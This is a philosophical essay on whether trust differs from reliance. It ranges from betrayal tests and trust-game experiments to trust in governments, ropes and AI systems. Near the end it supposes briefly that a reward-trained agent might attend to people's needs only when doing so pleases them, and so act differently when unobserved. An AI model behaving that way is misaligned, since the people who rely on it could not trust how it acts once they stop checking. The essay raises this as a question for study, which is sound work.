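Baier's point that trust leaves people some discretion gives another way to compare these accounts. *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer 2025) describes a case in which you agree to look after your friends' baby for two hours, and warn them that you have to catch a train to London soon afterwards for an important meeting. They don't come back, and you can't reach them. Should you miss the meeting, take the baby with you, or leave her with a new neighbour you hardly know?

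Hawley says that trustworthy people honour the spirit of their commitments. Shemmer answers that this rules out selling the baby into slavery but leaves many other options. In another of Shemmer's cases, Limor, who lives in Tokyo, asks her friend Deedee to buy an expensive bouquet in Jerusalem and take it to Samir. On the way, Deedee learns that Samir has died. She can't return the flowers because the florist has gone out of business, so she throws them away and goes to the cinema. Deedee was committed to delivering the flowers to Samir, which is now impossible, so it isn't clear which commitment she has broken. But she doesn't seem to have acted in a trustworthy way, since she could at least have taken them to Samir's children.

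Good will doesn't settle what a trustworthy person should do either. Limor is ill at home and asks Deedee for a yogurt with 3 per cent fat. The shop has only fat-free and 5 per cent yogurt. Deedee knows Limor dislikes the fat-free kind but buys it because she thinks it is better for Limor. Shemmer thinks this is untrustworthy even if Deedee is right about Limor's health. The answer also can't be to do whatever morality requires. If a police car prevents a gangster from carrying out a murder for his boss, morality requires him to tell the police about the plan, but telling them would hardly make him trustworthy towards his boss.

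Shemmer proposes, roughly, that a trustworthy person does what the truster, given their aim, would have wanted if they had foreseen the situation. The proposal needs some refinement because it could demand too much of the trusted person and because some trusters are irrational. Shemmer thinks it is compatible with most views about what motivates trustworthy people.

In *Navigating Vagueness*, Israel (2025) holds that we trust people to follow the rules that make up a relationship, not to perform particular actions. Limor trusts Deedee to act as a friend should, which includes what Deedee does with the flowers after Samir's death. The rules of friendship are vague enough that friends can disagree about what they require. Israel regards this vagueness as a normal part of trust and a common source of disputes.

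On either proposal, Limor depends on Deedee to choose sensibly and can't check the choice from Tokyo. Like a parent choosing a babysitter, she would therefore be wise to consider Deedee's motives. This doesn't prove that a motive is part of trust, since Hawley can treat Deedee's fondness for Limor as Coleman would, as evidence that Deedee will do what she should.

Some philosophers suggest that the motive we count on depends on the role in which we trust someone. Limor might trust a courier with the flowers without caring why he does his job well. If she trusts Deedee as a friend, she probably expects Deedee to choose well at least partly out of friendship. She could then feel let down on learning that Deedee did so only because she was afraid of looking bad, even though the flowers went to the right people.

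## Is betrayal the right test, and is trust one thing?

If Limor would feel let down on learning why Deedee chose so carefully, many philosophers would take that as a sign that she had trusted Deedee and not merely relied on her. Baier and Holton use a version of this test, and so does Hawley when she asks whether you could feel betrayed by a colleague who eats her own lunch. All three also assume that trust is a single attitude, but both that assumption and the test itself are open to doubt.

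### The argument from betrayal

The test is based on the contrast between the shelf that gives way and the friend who sells your vase. McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes from this contrast that reliance nobody could betray isn't trust. If she is right, the confidence trickster doesn't trust his victim, and women who know their employer behaves decently only because he fears the law don't trust him.

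But the contrast supports a weaker conclusion than McLeod's. It shows that when someone can betray your reliance on them, you are doing more than you do when you rely on a shelf, but it doesn't follow that betrayal is possible every time you trust. Baier herself wrote more cautiously that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", and Stout complains in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* that most of the literature ignores the second half of the phrase.

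In *Betraying Trust*, Collin O'Neil (2017) thinks openness to betrayal is unlikely to be essential to trust. He had already resisted the idea in a 2012 article. He also distinguishes feeling betrayed from being betrayed, which philosophers tend to conflate. Suppose you come home to find your bicycle missing from the shed, and only your brother has the other key. You feel betrayed until he returns with the bicycle and a new set of brakes for your birthday. You trusted him and felt betrayed, but he hadn't betrayed you.

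O'Neil compares trust with friendship. How friends feel about each other may explain why disloyalty upsets them, but to explain why it is wrong, we also need to know what friends owe each other. Similarly, the readiness to feel betrayed that Holton describes is a state of mind, and the truster can have it whether or not anyone has wronged her.

For someone to betray your trust, O'Neil adds, they must know that you trust them. You might trust a stranger at an airport not to run off with your luggage while you go to the toilet. If he knows this and takes it, he may betray your trust. Suppose instead that he was wearing headphones and never noticed you, and he takes the luggage because it looks expensive. He has still stolen from you, but on O'Neil's condition he hasn't betrayed your trust. Your attitude to him could be exactly the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how the possibility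 of betrayal could be what makes that attitude trust. A defender of the test could say that trust is an attitude people could betray *if they knew about it*. That is a reasonable repair, but it makes the test more complicated.

There can also be betrayal without trust. Hawley mentions Judas. If Jesus knew that Judas would hand him over, Jesus can't have trusted him not to, but Judas still betrayed him.

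Matthew Bennett argues in *Demoralising Trust* (2021) that trust can fail even when nobody has done anything wrong. He thinks this happens especially between people who are close, because they often expect more of each other than morality demands. One of his examples is a friendship that dissolves because one friend has changed and they no longer share their old interests. The other friend may suffer as much as if she had been betrayed, but she has no one to blame. If she was counting on him to go on caring about her and he no longer does, her trust seems to have failed, although some friendships may end without any failure of trust. Bennett also notes that Holton, in a 2017 paper with Jacopo Domenicucci, drew back from his earlier emphasis on betrayal.

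If these doubts are sound, we can still infer trust from betrayal in most cases, but we can't infer a lack of trust from the fact that betrayal was impossible. On Hawley's account, you don't trust the colleague who brings extra lunch out of kindness, because she has no commitment to feed you. Baier can now answer that you did trust in her kindness, and that she was free to stop being kind.

### What odds people demand of a stranger

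Economists have tried to measure how much the prospect of betrayal matters to people. If relying on a stranger is just a bet, as Coleman thought, people should treat it like any other bet with the same odds and payoffs. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested this on 145 Boston-area students.

In their trust game, the first player could choose $10 each for herself and an anonymous partner, or let the partner choose between $15 each and a split of $22 for him and $8 for her. She stood to gain $5 or lose $2, so by Coleman's formula the risk was worth taking if the chance of a fair partner was above 2 / (5 + 2), or about 29 per cent.

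The experimenters asked her how likely a fair partner would have to be before she would take the risk. If they had asked only whether she would take it, she might have refused simply because she thinks most strangers are greedy. The lowest odds she would accept shouldn't depend on how greedy she thinks they are. The partners privately chose what they would do. If the share of fair partners was at least as high as the odds she had demanded, her own partner's choice decided what she got. Otherwise, she got the $10. She had no reason to exaggerate, because demanding higher odds than she needed could only make her miss a gamble she would have liked.

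Two other groups faced the same payoffs, but a marble drawn from an urn decided the outcome. People in one group had no partner. In the other, the marble also decided whether a partner, who had no say, got $15 or $22.

| What decided the outcome | First players | Mean odds demanded | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with no partner | 25 | 37% | 30% |
| Chance, with a passive partner | 29 | 32% | 29% |
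| The partner's choice | 31 | 54% | 50% |

People therefore demanded much better odds to rely on a person than on an urn. Envy of a partner who might get $22 can't explain the gap, because the passive partner could get $22 too. The two groups that relied on chance didn't differ significantly from each other. In the trust game, 9 of the 31 partners were fair, almost exactly the break-even share, so more than half of the first players kept their $10.

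A rough calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Take a player who cares only about her average result and demands odds of 54 per cent. If *x* is what the bad outcome is worth to her, then

0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × *x* = 10

and *x* is about $4.13. She would actually receive $8, so she behaves as if the partner's greed cost her almost $4 more. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this extra loss a betrayal cost. They admit that their data would also fit other explanations. People may dislike giving up control, or having to judge a stranger, or owing their winnings to somebody's kindness. They prefer betrayal because, in other experiments, employers who had offered high wages would pay to punish workers who then shirked, and a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain that.

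Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and people again generally demanded better odds from a person than from chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 per cent in the American, Swiss and Brazilian samples. *Group identity and betrayal* (2022) describes two laboratory experiments with people randomly assigned to social groups, one shortly after the assignment and one seven months later. People showed betrayal aversion in the first experiment, but they were not more averse to betrayal by their own group than by outsiders in either experiment. That is a little surprising if, as Cogley thinks, betrayal is the rupture of an important relationship, although these groups may not have mattered much to their members.

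Other researchers have found the opposite of betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, changed the method by telling players the chance that a partner was trustworthy, which was either 46 or 80 per cent. Players could keep $5 or hand it to the partner for a chance of getting $10 back, and they also made a choice about a lottery. At 46 per cent, handing over the money brings back only $4.60 on average, so someone who cares only about money and doesn't enjoy gambling should keep the $5. But people may hand it over because they feel tense and uneasy when they signal distrust, as Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*. They say people may trust a stranger while remaining sceptical about him, and call this principled trustfulness.

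Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues (2019) found no sign that betrayal aversion guided people's decisions in two laboratory studies with 839 participants (*The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions*). The University of Cologne's summary of the group's findings makes the stronger claim that participants were consistently more willing to take a risk on a person than on a lottery with the same payoffs and odds. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer accept that self-interest explains some of the trust in such games, but they think a norm drives it.

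The difference in method may explain some of the conflict. Naming the odds you would need doesn't judge anyone in particular, but keeping your $5 when a partner is waiting for it can suggest that you distrust them, much like asking a second passer-by for directions in front of the first. People could both dread being cheated and dislike insulting a stranger, and which of these has more influence could depend on how the experimenter puts the question.

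Either way, people don't seem to treat reliance on a person as another gamble. This doesn't refute Coleman, who can count the pain of being cheated as part of the loss *L*, and the discomfort of insulting someone as a reason not to refuse the bet. Nor does it support the view that trust includes a readiness to feel betrayed. The most common answer in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game was 75 per cent. A player who demands such odds because she dreads betrayal is reluctant to trust, so her dread seems more like an obstacle to trust than a part of it. And the experiments can't show whether a partner who takes the $22 has betrayed anyone. He made no promise, and the first player might resent him whether or not he owed her a fair split.

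### Is there one attitude to define?

Thomas Simpson thinks philosophers have failed to agree on a definition of trust because there is no single attitude to define. He argued this in a 2012 article, "What Is Trust?", and again in his 2023 book *Trust: A Philosophical Study*.

Part of Simpson's case is that every definition of trust has counterexamples. Some ruthless businesspeople might secretly agree to raise their prices one after another. The one who goes first has to trust the others to follow, but she feels no warmth or optimism towards them, only confidence in her calculations. This example counts against Baier and Jones's early view. A two-year-old who looks forward to breakfast trusts her father because he loves her, but she has no idea of obligation or resentment, which counts against Holton and Nickel. Simpson cites Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* against those who treat trust as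 a belief. Bishop Myriel takes in a former convict, Jean Valjean, who steals his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, the bishop denies that there was any theft, gives him the candlesticks as well, and tells him that he has promised to become an honest man. Simpson thinks the bishop trusts Valjean, even though Valjean has made no such promise and the bishop has excellent evidence that he is a thief.

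We also use the word "trust" in many ways. A man who says he will trust his wife and not be jealous seems to be talking about a feeling. If he tells a friend that he trusts her to bring the car back on time, he expects something of her. If he vows to trust her no matter what, he is making a decision. We even apply the word to actions, as when soldiers follow a scout and trust him to spot an ambush. These uses are related, unlike the two meanings of "bank". Simpson thinks they all grew from one root notion, reliance on other people's free cooperation, which speakers adapted to different situations. Getting people to cooperate through threats, deceit or manipulation falls outside the root notion, because they aren't cooperating freely.

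Simpson doubts that philosophers lack a definition only because they haven't tried hard enough, since the existing accounts already cover the main approaches and all of them run into trouble. A better defence of a single definition is that philosophers never meant it to cover every use of the word. We say that we trust the fog will clear, for example, and no one considers this a counterexample to Baier. Philosophers wanted to define what distinguishes relying on a friend from relying on a shelf, but they mostly used the betrayal test to identify that difference. If some trust can't be betrayed, the test can't show that all trust is a single attitude, which also weakens the case for a single definition.

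### Two ways in which trust matters

Simpson therefore suggests that we ask why trust matters before we ask what it is. It matters partly for its results (its instrumental value), since people who can rely on others get more done. In surveys, people who think that most others deserve trust tend to be happier and live longer, and countries with many such people tend to have faster economic growth. These correlations don't show what causes what.

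Trust also matters for what it contributes to relationships. Trusting someone expresses respect for her as a person who can make up her own mind, and trust between friends is part of what makes them friends. Simpson calls this interpersonal value. He points out that threats and lies can sometimes work better than trust, as the survival of dictatorships shows, but that even then we lose something if we choose them.

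To show that the two values differ, Simpson imagines an egoist, someone who acts only for her own good. Trust is very useful to her because she can't both do her own accounts and repair her own roof, and it is easier to take an honest builder at his word than to watch him all day. She may also notice that people work harder for someone who seems to respect them, and pretend to respect them. But she can't have a trusting friendship, because that involves caring about the friend for his own sake. Simpson concludes that trust must have another kind of value, since the egoist can fully endorse its instrumental value and still miss out on such friendships.

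A critic could say that the egoist lacks friendship rather than some further value of trust. Simpson's best answer is that friends' trust can't easily be separated from their friendship. When you trust a friend, you let your guard down and invite him to do the same. You make no such invitation when you trust someone to change a tyre on your car, and it would be odd if he responded by asking you to change one on his.

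The two values can conflict. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, a young doctor, Lydgate, is plausibly rumoured to have taken a bribe. Some of Dorothea's friends want to wait for the evidence, but she refuses because she thinks doubting Lydgate would be a failure of friendship. If all that mattered were avoiding mistakes about people, she should wait too. Simpson therefore distinguishes trust constrained by the evidence from trust that goes beyond it for the sake of a relationship.

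This suggests a way to reconcile the rival accounts. Hardin may be describing trust that follows the evidence. The café owner wants bread at seven, so she wants a correct belief about the baker's interests, and an egoist in her position would want exactly the same. Baier and Jones may be describing trust that belongs to relationships, like an infant's trust in its parents or Ruth's in her friend Nora. Jones said that trust can be reasonable when the corresponding belief would not be, which is false of the kind of trust Hardin describes but may be true of Ruth's.

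But the division is less tidy than this. An egoist can rely on other people's good will and be glad of it. Baier's best argument for caring about a babysitter's motives, that parents can't watch him all evening, is about results. Hardin allows that love can give someone a reason to look after your interests. Their accounts differ mainly over what motivates the trusted person, whereas Simpson's distinction concerns what the truster has to gain. So Simpson's pluralism can explain why Hardin and Jones disagree about evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the baker has to wish the café owner well.

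Simpson doesn't treat the two kinds of trust as equal either. He argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, and that the main exception is when people are repairing a relationship after a betrayal. He thinks trust based on evidence can have interpersonal value as well, because people usually want to be trusted for what they are like. Nora would probably rather hear that Ruth believes her because of her ten years of honesty than because friends must stick together.

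### Which kind of trust can someone betray?

Even if there are several kinds of trust, people who say "But I trusted you" presumably have one of them in mind. O'Neil agrees with Simpson that trust may have no essence, so he looks for the kind whose betrayal is a wrong in itself.

He imagines a doctoral student, Andy, who wants to go to a conference but has mice to feed in the laboratory. If they starve, he will lose two years' work. Suppose he simply counts on a colleague, Sara, to feed them, though she has promised him nothing. If she finds out, she probably ought to help. But she could warn him in time or ask someone else to feed the mice, and any other colleague who knew about the problem might have the same duty. If she does one of these things, she hasn't wronged Andy, even if he was counting on her affection for him, since she doesn't owe him affection.

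If Sara has promised to feed the mice, she wrongs Andy by not feeding them. But she would wrong him just as much if he had never believed her promise, so this wrong doesn't depend on his trust. O'Neil thinks his trust adds an obligation. By believing that Sara reliably keeps promises of this kind, Andy honours her, and she owes it to him to live up to his good opinion. If she goes to the beach and lets the mice starve, she breaks her promise and also treats his opinion of her as worthless.

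Andy doesn't honour Sara in this way if he thinks she will feed the mice only because nothing more interesting is happening that weekend. Parents who lend their son the car without expecting him to look after it don't honour him either, though they may be doing him a favour. O'Neil considers whether gratitude for such a favour could explain betrayal, and decides that it can't, because wronging a benefactor is always ungrateful but isn't always a betrayal of trust. If Andy had trusted Sara with the mice as a favour to her, it would be ungrateful of her to borrow his car without asking, but she wouldn't be betraying that trust.

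This kind of trust combines a belief that someone is reliable with the thought that they owe you something. It excludes the tenant with the camera, who doesn't have a good opinion of the caretaker, and the police detective, who thinks her informer owes her nothing. It also excludes newborn babies. A mother who abandons her baby does it a terrible wrong, but on O'Neil's account she doesn't betray its trust, because the baby has no opinion of her character. Many people would find that hard to accept. A pluralist can at least add that the baby trusts its mother in some other sense.

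It is also odd to owe it to people to live up to an opinion we never asked them to have. O'Neil replies that this adds no burden, because Sara already had to feed the mice. But if trust requires nothing new of her, it may seem doubtful that she commits a second wrong by breaking her promise. Suppose she made the same promise to another student, Ben, who thought she would probably forget and so asked his sister to feed his mice as well. Sara forgets both promises, but a technician happens to save Andy's mice. Neither student has lost anything, and both can complain that she broke her word, but only Andy can add that he trusted her. O'Neil thinks this is a further complaint. Someone who disagrees has to say that Andy is merely more surprised than Ben, or more hurt.

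## Can a system be trusted?

Andy could also have left his mice with the university's animal-care service, an automatic feeder, or a computer program that watches the cages and decides how much food to release. In each case, he would lose two years' work if the mice starved. It would make some sense for him to tell the service that he had trusted it, but no sense to tell the feeder that, and philosophers disagree about whether it would make sense to tell the program.

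### Governments and firms

Hardin doubts that most people can trust a large institution such as a government. *Finding Trust in Government* (Faulkner, 2018) quotes him as calling such trust "conceptually and epistemologically impossible for most citizens in large modern societies". To trust a tax inspector in Hardin's sense, you would have to believe that it is in her own interest to look after your interests. A café owner can believe this about her baker because they deal with each other every morning, but you may never meet the inspector, who has thousands of other files.

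You also can't take your taxes elsewhere if she treats you badly. As Festenstein (2020) explains in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, Hardin regards this difference in power as a further obstacle to trust, because people who depend on a government can't hope to make it cooperate in return.

On Hardin's view, governments can still be reliable. A pensioner may be confident that her pension will arrive on the first of the month because it always has, just as Kant's neighbours were confident about when he would take his walk. Hardin also thinks that we often have good reason to distrust officials, since anyone can see that power lets them benefit themselves at other people's expense.

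That seems to make distrust too easy compared with trust. If we can judge officials' incentives well enough to distrust them, we should sometimes be able to see that their incentives are good. Festenstein points out that we can learn a lot about a politician by asking who benefits from her decisions and who funds her. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge*, grants that trust in government may be overrated, but thinks Hardin goes too far in calling such trust impossible.

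Baier's definition is broader and lets people trust "artificial" persons such as firms and nations, though she doesn't explain what a firm's good will would be. It might just be the good will of the people who work there. She remembers postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who told her what her postcards said as they handed them over. Because they took an interest in her plans, they knew when she had moved and brought her post to the new address without instructions.

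But a firm can also look after customers whom none of its staff know. A manufacturer may recall a kettle because its procedures require staff to act on every report of a burn. "Good will" may be too warm a term for this, but the procedures exist for the customers' sake. Jones took a similar view in 1996. She thought only things with wills can have good will, but she used "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies.

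Her other condition, that the person you trust should be moved by the thought that you are counting on them, is harder to apply to officials. Suppose you want permission to build an extension, and you tell the planning officer that you are counting on her. A friend should give that some weight, but Faulkner argues that an official who did so would be corrupt. She should respond to facts about your case, such as the height of the wall, not to your reliance on her.

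Faulkner concludes that citizens should trust individual officials only in the predictive sense, for instance because they believe the officials are conscientious. He also thinks that a government as a whole can't betray anyone's affective trust. He doubts that a government has the self-conscious agency to give your dependence its due weight. A car lacks that agency too, so it can't start *because* you need it to. But he allows what he calls generalized trust in government, which means expecting it to do right by its citizens and being optimistic that it will.

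The argument about corruption rules out less than it seems to. A housing officer who speeds up the claims of people with nowhere to sleep is responding to their dependence on her, and she isn't corrupt as long as she does the same for everyone in their position. But she must not treat a request as stronger because the person making it has appealed to her personally.

Festenstein avoids the problem by applying a commitment account like Hawley's to politics, so that a politician's feelings about you don't matter. The winner of an election can trust the loser to hand over power even if she thinks he would love to destroy her. Festenstein also discusses people who felt that the British prime minister Tony Blair had betrayed them over the invasion of Iraq. They complained that he hadn't been honest with the public, and they could have made that complaint even if his policies had only benefited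 them.

This is a strong reply to Hardin, because you can often find out what a minister has undertaken to do without knowing whether your interests matter to her. It also explains why people who argue about political trust are often arguing about what a job requires. Citizens who agree on what a president has done may still disagree about whether he betrayed their trust, because they disagree about what presidents owe them.

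But the commitment account has the same trouble here as it had with the tenant and her camera. Suppose the loser hands over power only because the army would otherwise force him out. He has met his commitment, and the winner was right to count on him, but many people would say that she was trusting the army rather than the loser.

Festenstein is writing about the people who hold offices, but he notes that distrust of an institution can be different. You might distrust a police officer because he takes bribes, which breaks the rules of his job. You might also distrust him because he follows unjust rules, in which case your objection is to the police force.

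Institutions can at least have commitments of their own. The animal-care service can agree in writing to feed Andy's mice. If it fails, it can apologise, compensate him and change its procedures, even if everyone who worked there when he signed the form has left. On a commitment account of trust, he can therefore trust the service without knowing any of its staff.

### Ropes and the ground

The automatic feeder can't agree to anything or apologise. Most philosophers would say that Andy merely relies on it, and that he is speaking loosely if he says he trusts it. Jones wrote in the same 1996 paper that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

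The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that one form of trust is relying on something without asking whether it will do its job. A novice climber keeps testing the rope and telling herself that it will hold. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope at all, which leaves her free to think about the climb. Both rely on the rope, but Nguyen says that only the experienced climber fully trusts it.

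Nguyen compares this attitude with Holton's account of resolutions. If you resolve to go running every morning, you intend to run, and you also intend not to let anything change your mind when the alarm goes off. Similarly, the climber is disposed to accept that the rope will hold, and also to brush aside questions about whether it will. She would think again if she saw a frayed patch, but not because of a passing worry. He thinks we need such attitudes because we don't have enough attention to keep checking everything we depend on.

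You can have the attitude and still ask general questions about what you trust. Nguyen imagines a scientist named Esi who studies how memory goes wrong and knows that her own is fallible. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment.

His best evidence is a car accident in which another driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards, his opinion of the average driver's good will and responsiveness hadn't changed, and he still had to rely on other drivers, but he couldn't stop being suspicious of them. If he is right that he had lost his trust in them, trust can disappear while our beliefs about people's motives stay the same.

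The account also easily accommodates the trust of small children, which has been a problem for almost every other theory. Nguyen's toddler doesn't hesitate to eat whatever his father gives him. This form of trust requires nothing more, so he needn't have any idea of good will or obligation.

Nguyen accepts Baier's view that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, so he has to explain how a rope could betray anyone. He starts from the way people talk. A woman who lived through an earthquake wrote that being betrayed by the ground "feels like the ultimate treachery". People also say that their hands or their memory have betrayed them. Nguyen suggests that when we stop questioning something, we make it part of how we think and act, almost as if it were part of us. When it fails, we feel much as we do when our own hands won't do what we want.

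His 2021 New Statesman essay applies this idea to shopping. If he buys whatever someone else has put on a shared list, he treats her thinking as equal to his own for that purpose, and Google Docs as equal to his memory. He says this openness is efficient but dangerous, because we let things into our thinking without checking them.

An opponent can reply that all this is a figure of speech, and that "I trust the rope" just means "I'm sure the rope will hold". Nguyen answers with a warning in a trail-running manual not to trust stiles and wooden bridges. Runners often have to step on these anyway, so the warning can't mean that they shouldn't rely on them. This answer rebuts only the view that trusting an object means relying on it in any way at all. The runners also lack confidence in the bridges, so the warning could simply be against *confident* reliance. The car accident is harder to explain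 away, since Nguyen's opinion of other drivers hadn't changed.

Nguyen adds that even if "betrayed by the ground" is a metaphor, people must have a reason for choosing it. Shock isn't enough to explain the choice, because if you reach for a stair that isn't there, you get a nasty shock without feeling that the staircase has betrayed you. Nguyen's comparison with our own hands explains more, since an earthquake disturbs something that people build their lives on. The victims still have no one to resent, though, and Nguyen says clearly that he isn't trying to make objects the target of moral criticism.

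The unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes also occurs where hardly anyone would speak of trust. An extortionist may have frightened a shopkeeper so thoroughly that he no longer wonders whether she will pay. His unquestioning attitude towards her rests entirely on a threat. Nguyen can accept this, because he offers his account alongside the accounts of trust between people, not as a replacement for them. But then he is answering a different question from theirs, about how deeply we have come to depend on something, and he leaves open whether that thing owes us anything.

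Sanford Goldberg offers another explanation of why people feel betrayed by products. If your phone fails, he thinks, you really feel betrayed by the company that made it. Nguyen replies that a climber wondering whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, not what the manufacturer intended. He also observes that some modern products do things that their makers can't fully understand or control, and his main example is machine learning.

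### Ryan's argument about AI

Philosophers began to argue about artificial intelligence (AI) in these terms partly because governments had started to call for "trustworthy AI". An expert group set up by the European Commission had adopted the view that people should be able to build a relationship of trust with it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this is a mistake, because we can rely on AI but can't trust it. His argument has four steps:

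1. Accounts of trust are rational, affective or normative.
2. On a rational account, to trust something is to predict confidently that it will perform. AI can meet this condition, but meeting it amounts only to being reliable.
3. On an affective account, whatever we trust must have feelings or motives such as good will, and AI has none.
4. On a normative account, we must be able to hold whatever we trust responsible for what it does, and we can't do this with AI.

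Coleman would reject the second step. If Andy is 99 per cent sure that the program will feed his mice, and the bet is worth taking, then on Coleman's account he trusts it. When Ryan claims that Andy only relies on the program, he assumes that trust requires more than reliance, which most philosophers accept but Coleman denies.

Hardin's account is also rational, but it gives a different result. The program has nothing to gain from Andy's custom, so it has no interest that could encapsulate his. The company that sells the program does have such an interest, because it wants him to renew his licence, so on Hardin's view he may be able to trust the company. But Andy will renew for a program he likes, which might not be the best one for the mice.

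The step about feelings makes a claim about trust and a claim about machines. On the first, a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening might believe that it is fond of him. If it has no feelings, he is wrong, but his mistake doesn't show that he doesn't trust it. The landlady trusted her lodger although he didn't deserve it, and people who believe a skilful fraudster's show of affection trust him too. If Ryan's premises are true, they show that AI can't be *trustworthy* in Baier's sense, but not that nobody can trust it.

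Even as an argument about trustworthiness, this step works only if trustworthiness requires good will. The case of the doctor who can't stand her patient suggests that it doesn't, and Jones dropped the requirement in 2012. A lack of feelings would therefore rule out trustworthiness on Baier's account but not on Jones's later one.

Ryan made the claim about machines in 2020, before large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) became everyday companions and assistants. A modern system can tell Andy that it cares about his mice and sound sincere, which makes the widower's mistake, if it is one, much easier to make. Such statements are weak evidence that the system cares, because a program trained on human writing would produce them whether or not it had feelings.

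The fourth step concerns responsibility. Andy can correct the program or replace it, but it would seem odd to resent it. A language model can apologise for a mistake, and may even do it well, but Ryan would say that no one is answering for the mistake when it does.

People who accept talk of trusting AI often point out that we already trust other nonhuman things, such as animals and institutions. *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, which rejects trust in AI, lists this among the arguments it has to answer. A blind man crossing a road with his guide dog seems to trust the dog, although nobody would hold it responsible as they would a person. The animal-care service is the opposite case, since it has no feelings but we can hold it responsible. Someone who accepts both examples can't rule out trusting AI just because it lacks feelings, or just because we can't blame it, though neither example shows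 that AI is trustworthy.

Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI encourages people to think of it as human and diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If a hospital says that its diagnostic software "let us down", patients may forget to ask who bought the software and who tested it. This is a good reason for hospitals to be careful about what they say, but it isn't evidence about what trust is.

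### Three replies

One reply is that we can't trust the machine itself but do trust people through it. In a 2022 paper on medical AI, Nickel describes a doctor who gives a system the authority to answer a medical question, such as whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy. By inviting her to rely on the system in this way, its developers take on commitments to her. Nickel suggests that the developers exercise this authority, with the software as their instrument, so he doesn't have to say that the doctor trusts the software.

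Nickel's view makes good use of Baier's idea of discretion. The doctor can't check every judgement the system makes, just as a parent can't supervise a babysitter from the theatre, but on Nickel's view she knows whom to hold to account. The developers can't predict every output, but this isn't a fatal objection, because a dog's owner can't predict everything the dog does either and still has to pay for any damage it causes.

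But the doctor may think highly of the developers and still wonder whether their system works on scans from her hospital's old machine. That question isn't about anyone's honesty, and it puts her in the same position as the climber with the old rope. So Nickel's reply explains whom she can complain to better than it explains her attitude to the system.

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp defend a bolder reply in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that an AI system can have obligations because it has a function. On their account, a program whose function is to detect tumours ought to detect them, and it is trustworthy in that respect to the extent that it is disposed to do so, even if it has no feelings or will.

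Simion and Kelp's account stretches the word "obligation". A shelf also has a function, and it malfunctions if it drops a vase, but it doesn't owe the vase's owner anything. If having a function is enough, shelves can be trustworthy too, and the contrast between trust and reliance that philosophers started from disappears. A system's function can also conflict with its user's interests. Suppose a company designs a gambling app to keep people playing for as long as possible, and it does this very well. Simion and Kelp can say that the app is trustworthy only as a means of keeping people playing, but the player wants to know whether he can trust it with his savings.

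A third reply is that an AI system might meet the condition Jones set in 2012, by giving enough weight to the fact that someone is counting on it. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent, a language model that can use other software to carry out tasks, to book her a train. She adds that her mother's operation is at nine and that she is counting on the agent to get her there. The agent chooses an earlier train than it would have for a leisure trip, checks for engineering works and finds a later bus in case the train doesn't run. It seems to have done what a trustworthy friend would do.

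The agent adapted a whole plan to her purpose, while a thermostat has only one response, so it is a little unfair for a sceptic to say that her words merely changed the agent's output as a cold room changes a thermostat's. But responding to being counted on isn't enough to make someone trustworthy, because frightened people do it too. Jones rules them out by asking what they would do if you couldn't punish them.

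Something similar could be true of the agent. Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and a system might have learned to attend to people's needs only when doing so was likely to please them. The training alone doesn't prove this. Children learn to be considerate partly through praise, and many stay considerate when nobody is there to praise them. To apply Jones's test, one would have to find out what the agent does when the woman will never learn how carefully it checked.

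Passing the test wouldn't make the agent trustworthy towards everyone. If a stranger tells a pharmacy's system that he is counting on it to release his pills a week early, it should go by his prescription and ignore the appeal, as Faulkner's planning officer should. Jones can allow for this because she thinks other reasons can outweigh someone's reliance. But a system that serves both a pharmacy and its customers will often have to decide whose reliance matters more.

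Jones excluded machines from trust in 1996 because they had no wills. In the same sentence she accepted that an agent could be artificial, though she may have been thinking only of firms. If a machine turned out to have a will in her broad sense, her reason for excluding it would no longer apply.

### What is in dispute

Chen (2021) distinguishes several kinds of sceptic about trust in AI. One thinks that people rely on AI without trusting it. Another denies that AI has intentionality, the philosopher's word for the way beliefs and intentions are *about* something. These sceptics need different answers. Suppose two engineers agree about everything Andy's feeding program does and how it works, but one says he trusts it and the other says he only relies on it. Their disagreement is about the concept of trust, so no experiment on the program could settle it.

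Viehoff (2023) argues in *Making Trust Safe for AI* that we should treat such disagreements as questions about which concept of trust would serve us best. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain what people do, and fit how they feel when something lets them down. It should also make sense of distrust, and Viehoff thinks philosophers have overlooked a problem this raises for the narrower accounts. If we can trust only agents, presumably we can distrust only agents. A patient who suspects that a diagnostic system works badly for people like her could then decline to rely on it, but she couldn't, strictly speaking, distrust it. Ryan could answer that she can still distrust the hospital, which is probably the right target for her complaint.

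*(E)-Trust and Its Function* also starts from what the concept of trust is for. Drawing on Jones and Simpson, it argues that trust and trustworthiness help people overcome their vulnerability, and concludes that we shouldn't apply either word to our relations with AI. It rejects the argument that some people plainly do feel trust towards AI. That argument does prove little, since people also fear harmless spiders. But an appeal to Jones can also support the other side, because if some machines came to respond to our dependence on them and others didn't, we would want a word for the difference.

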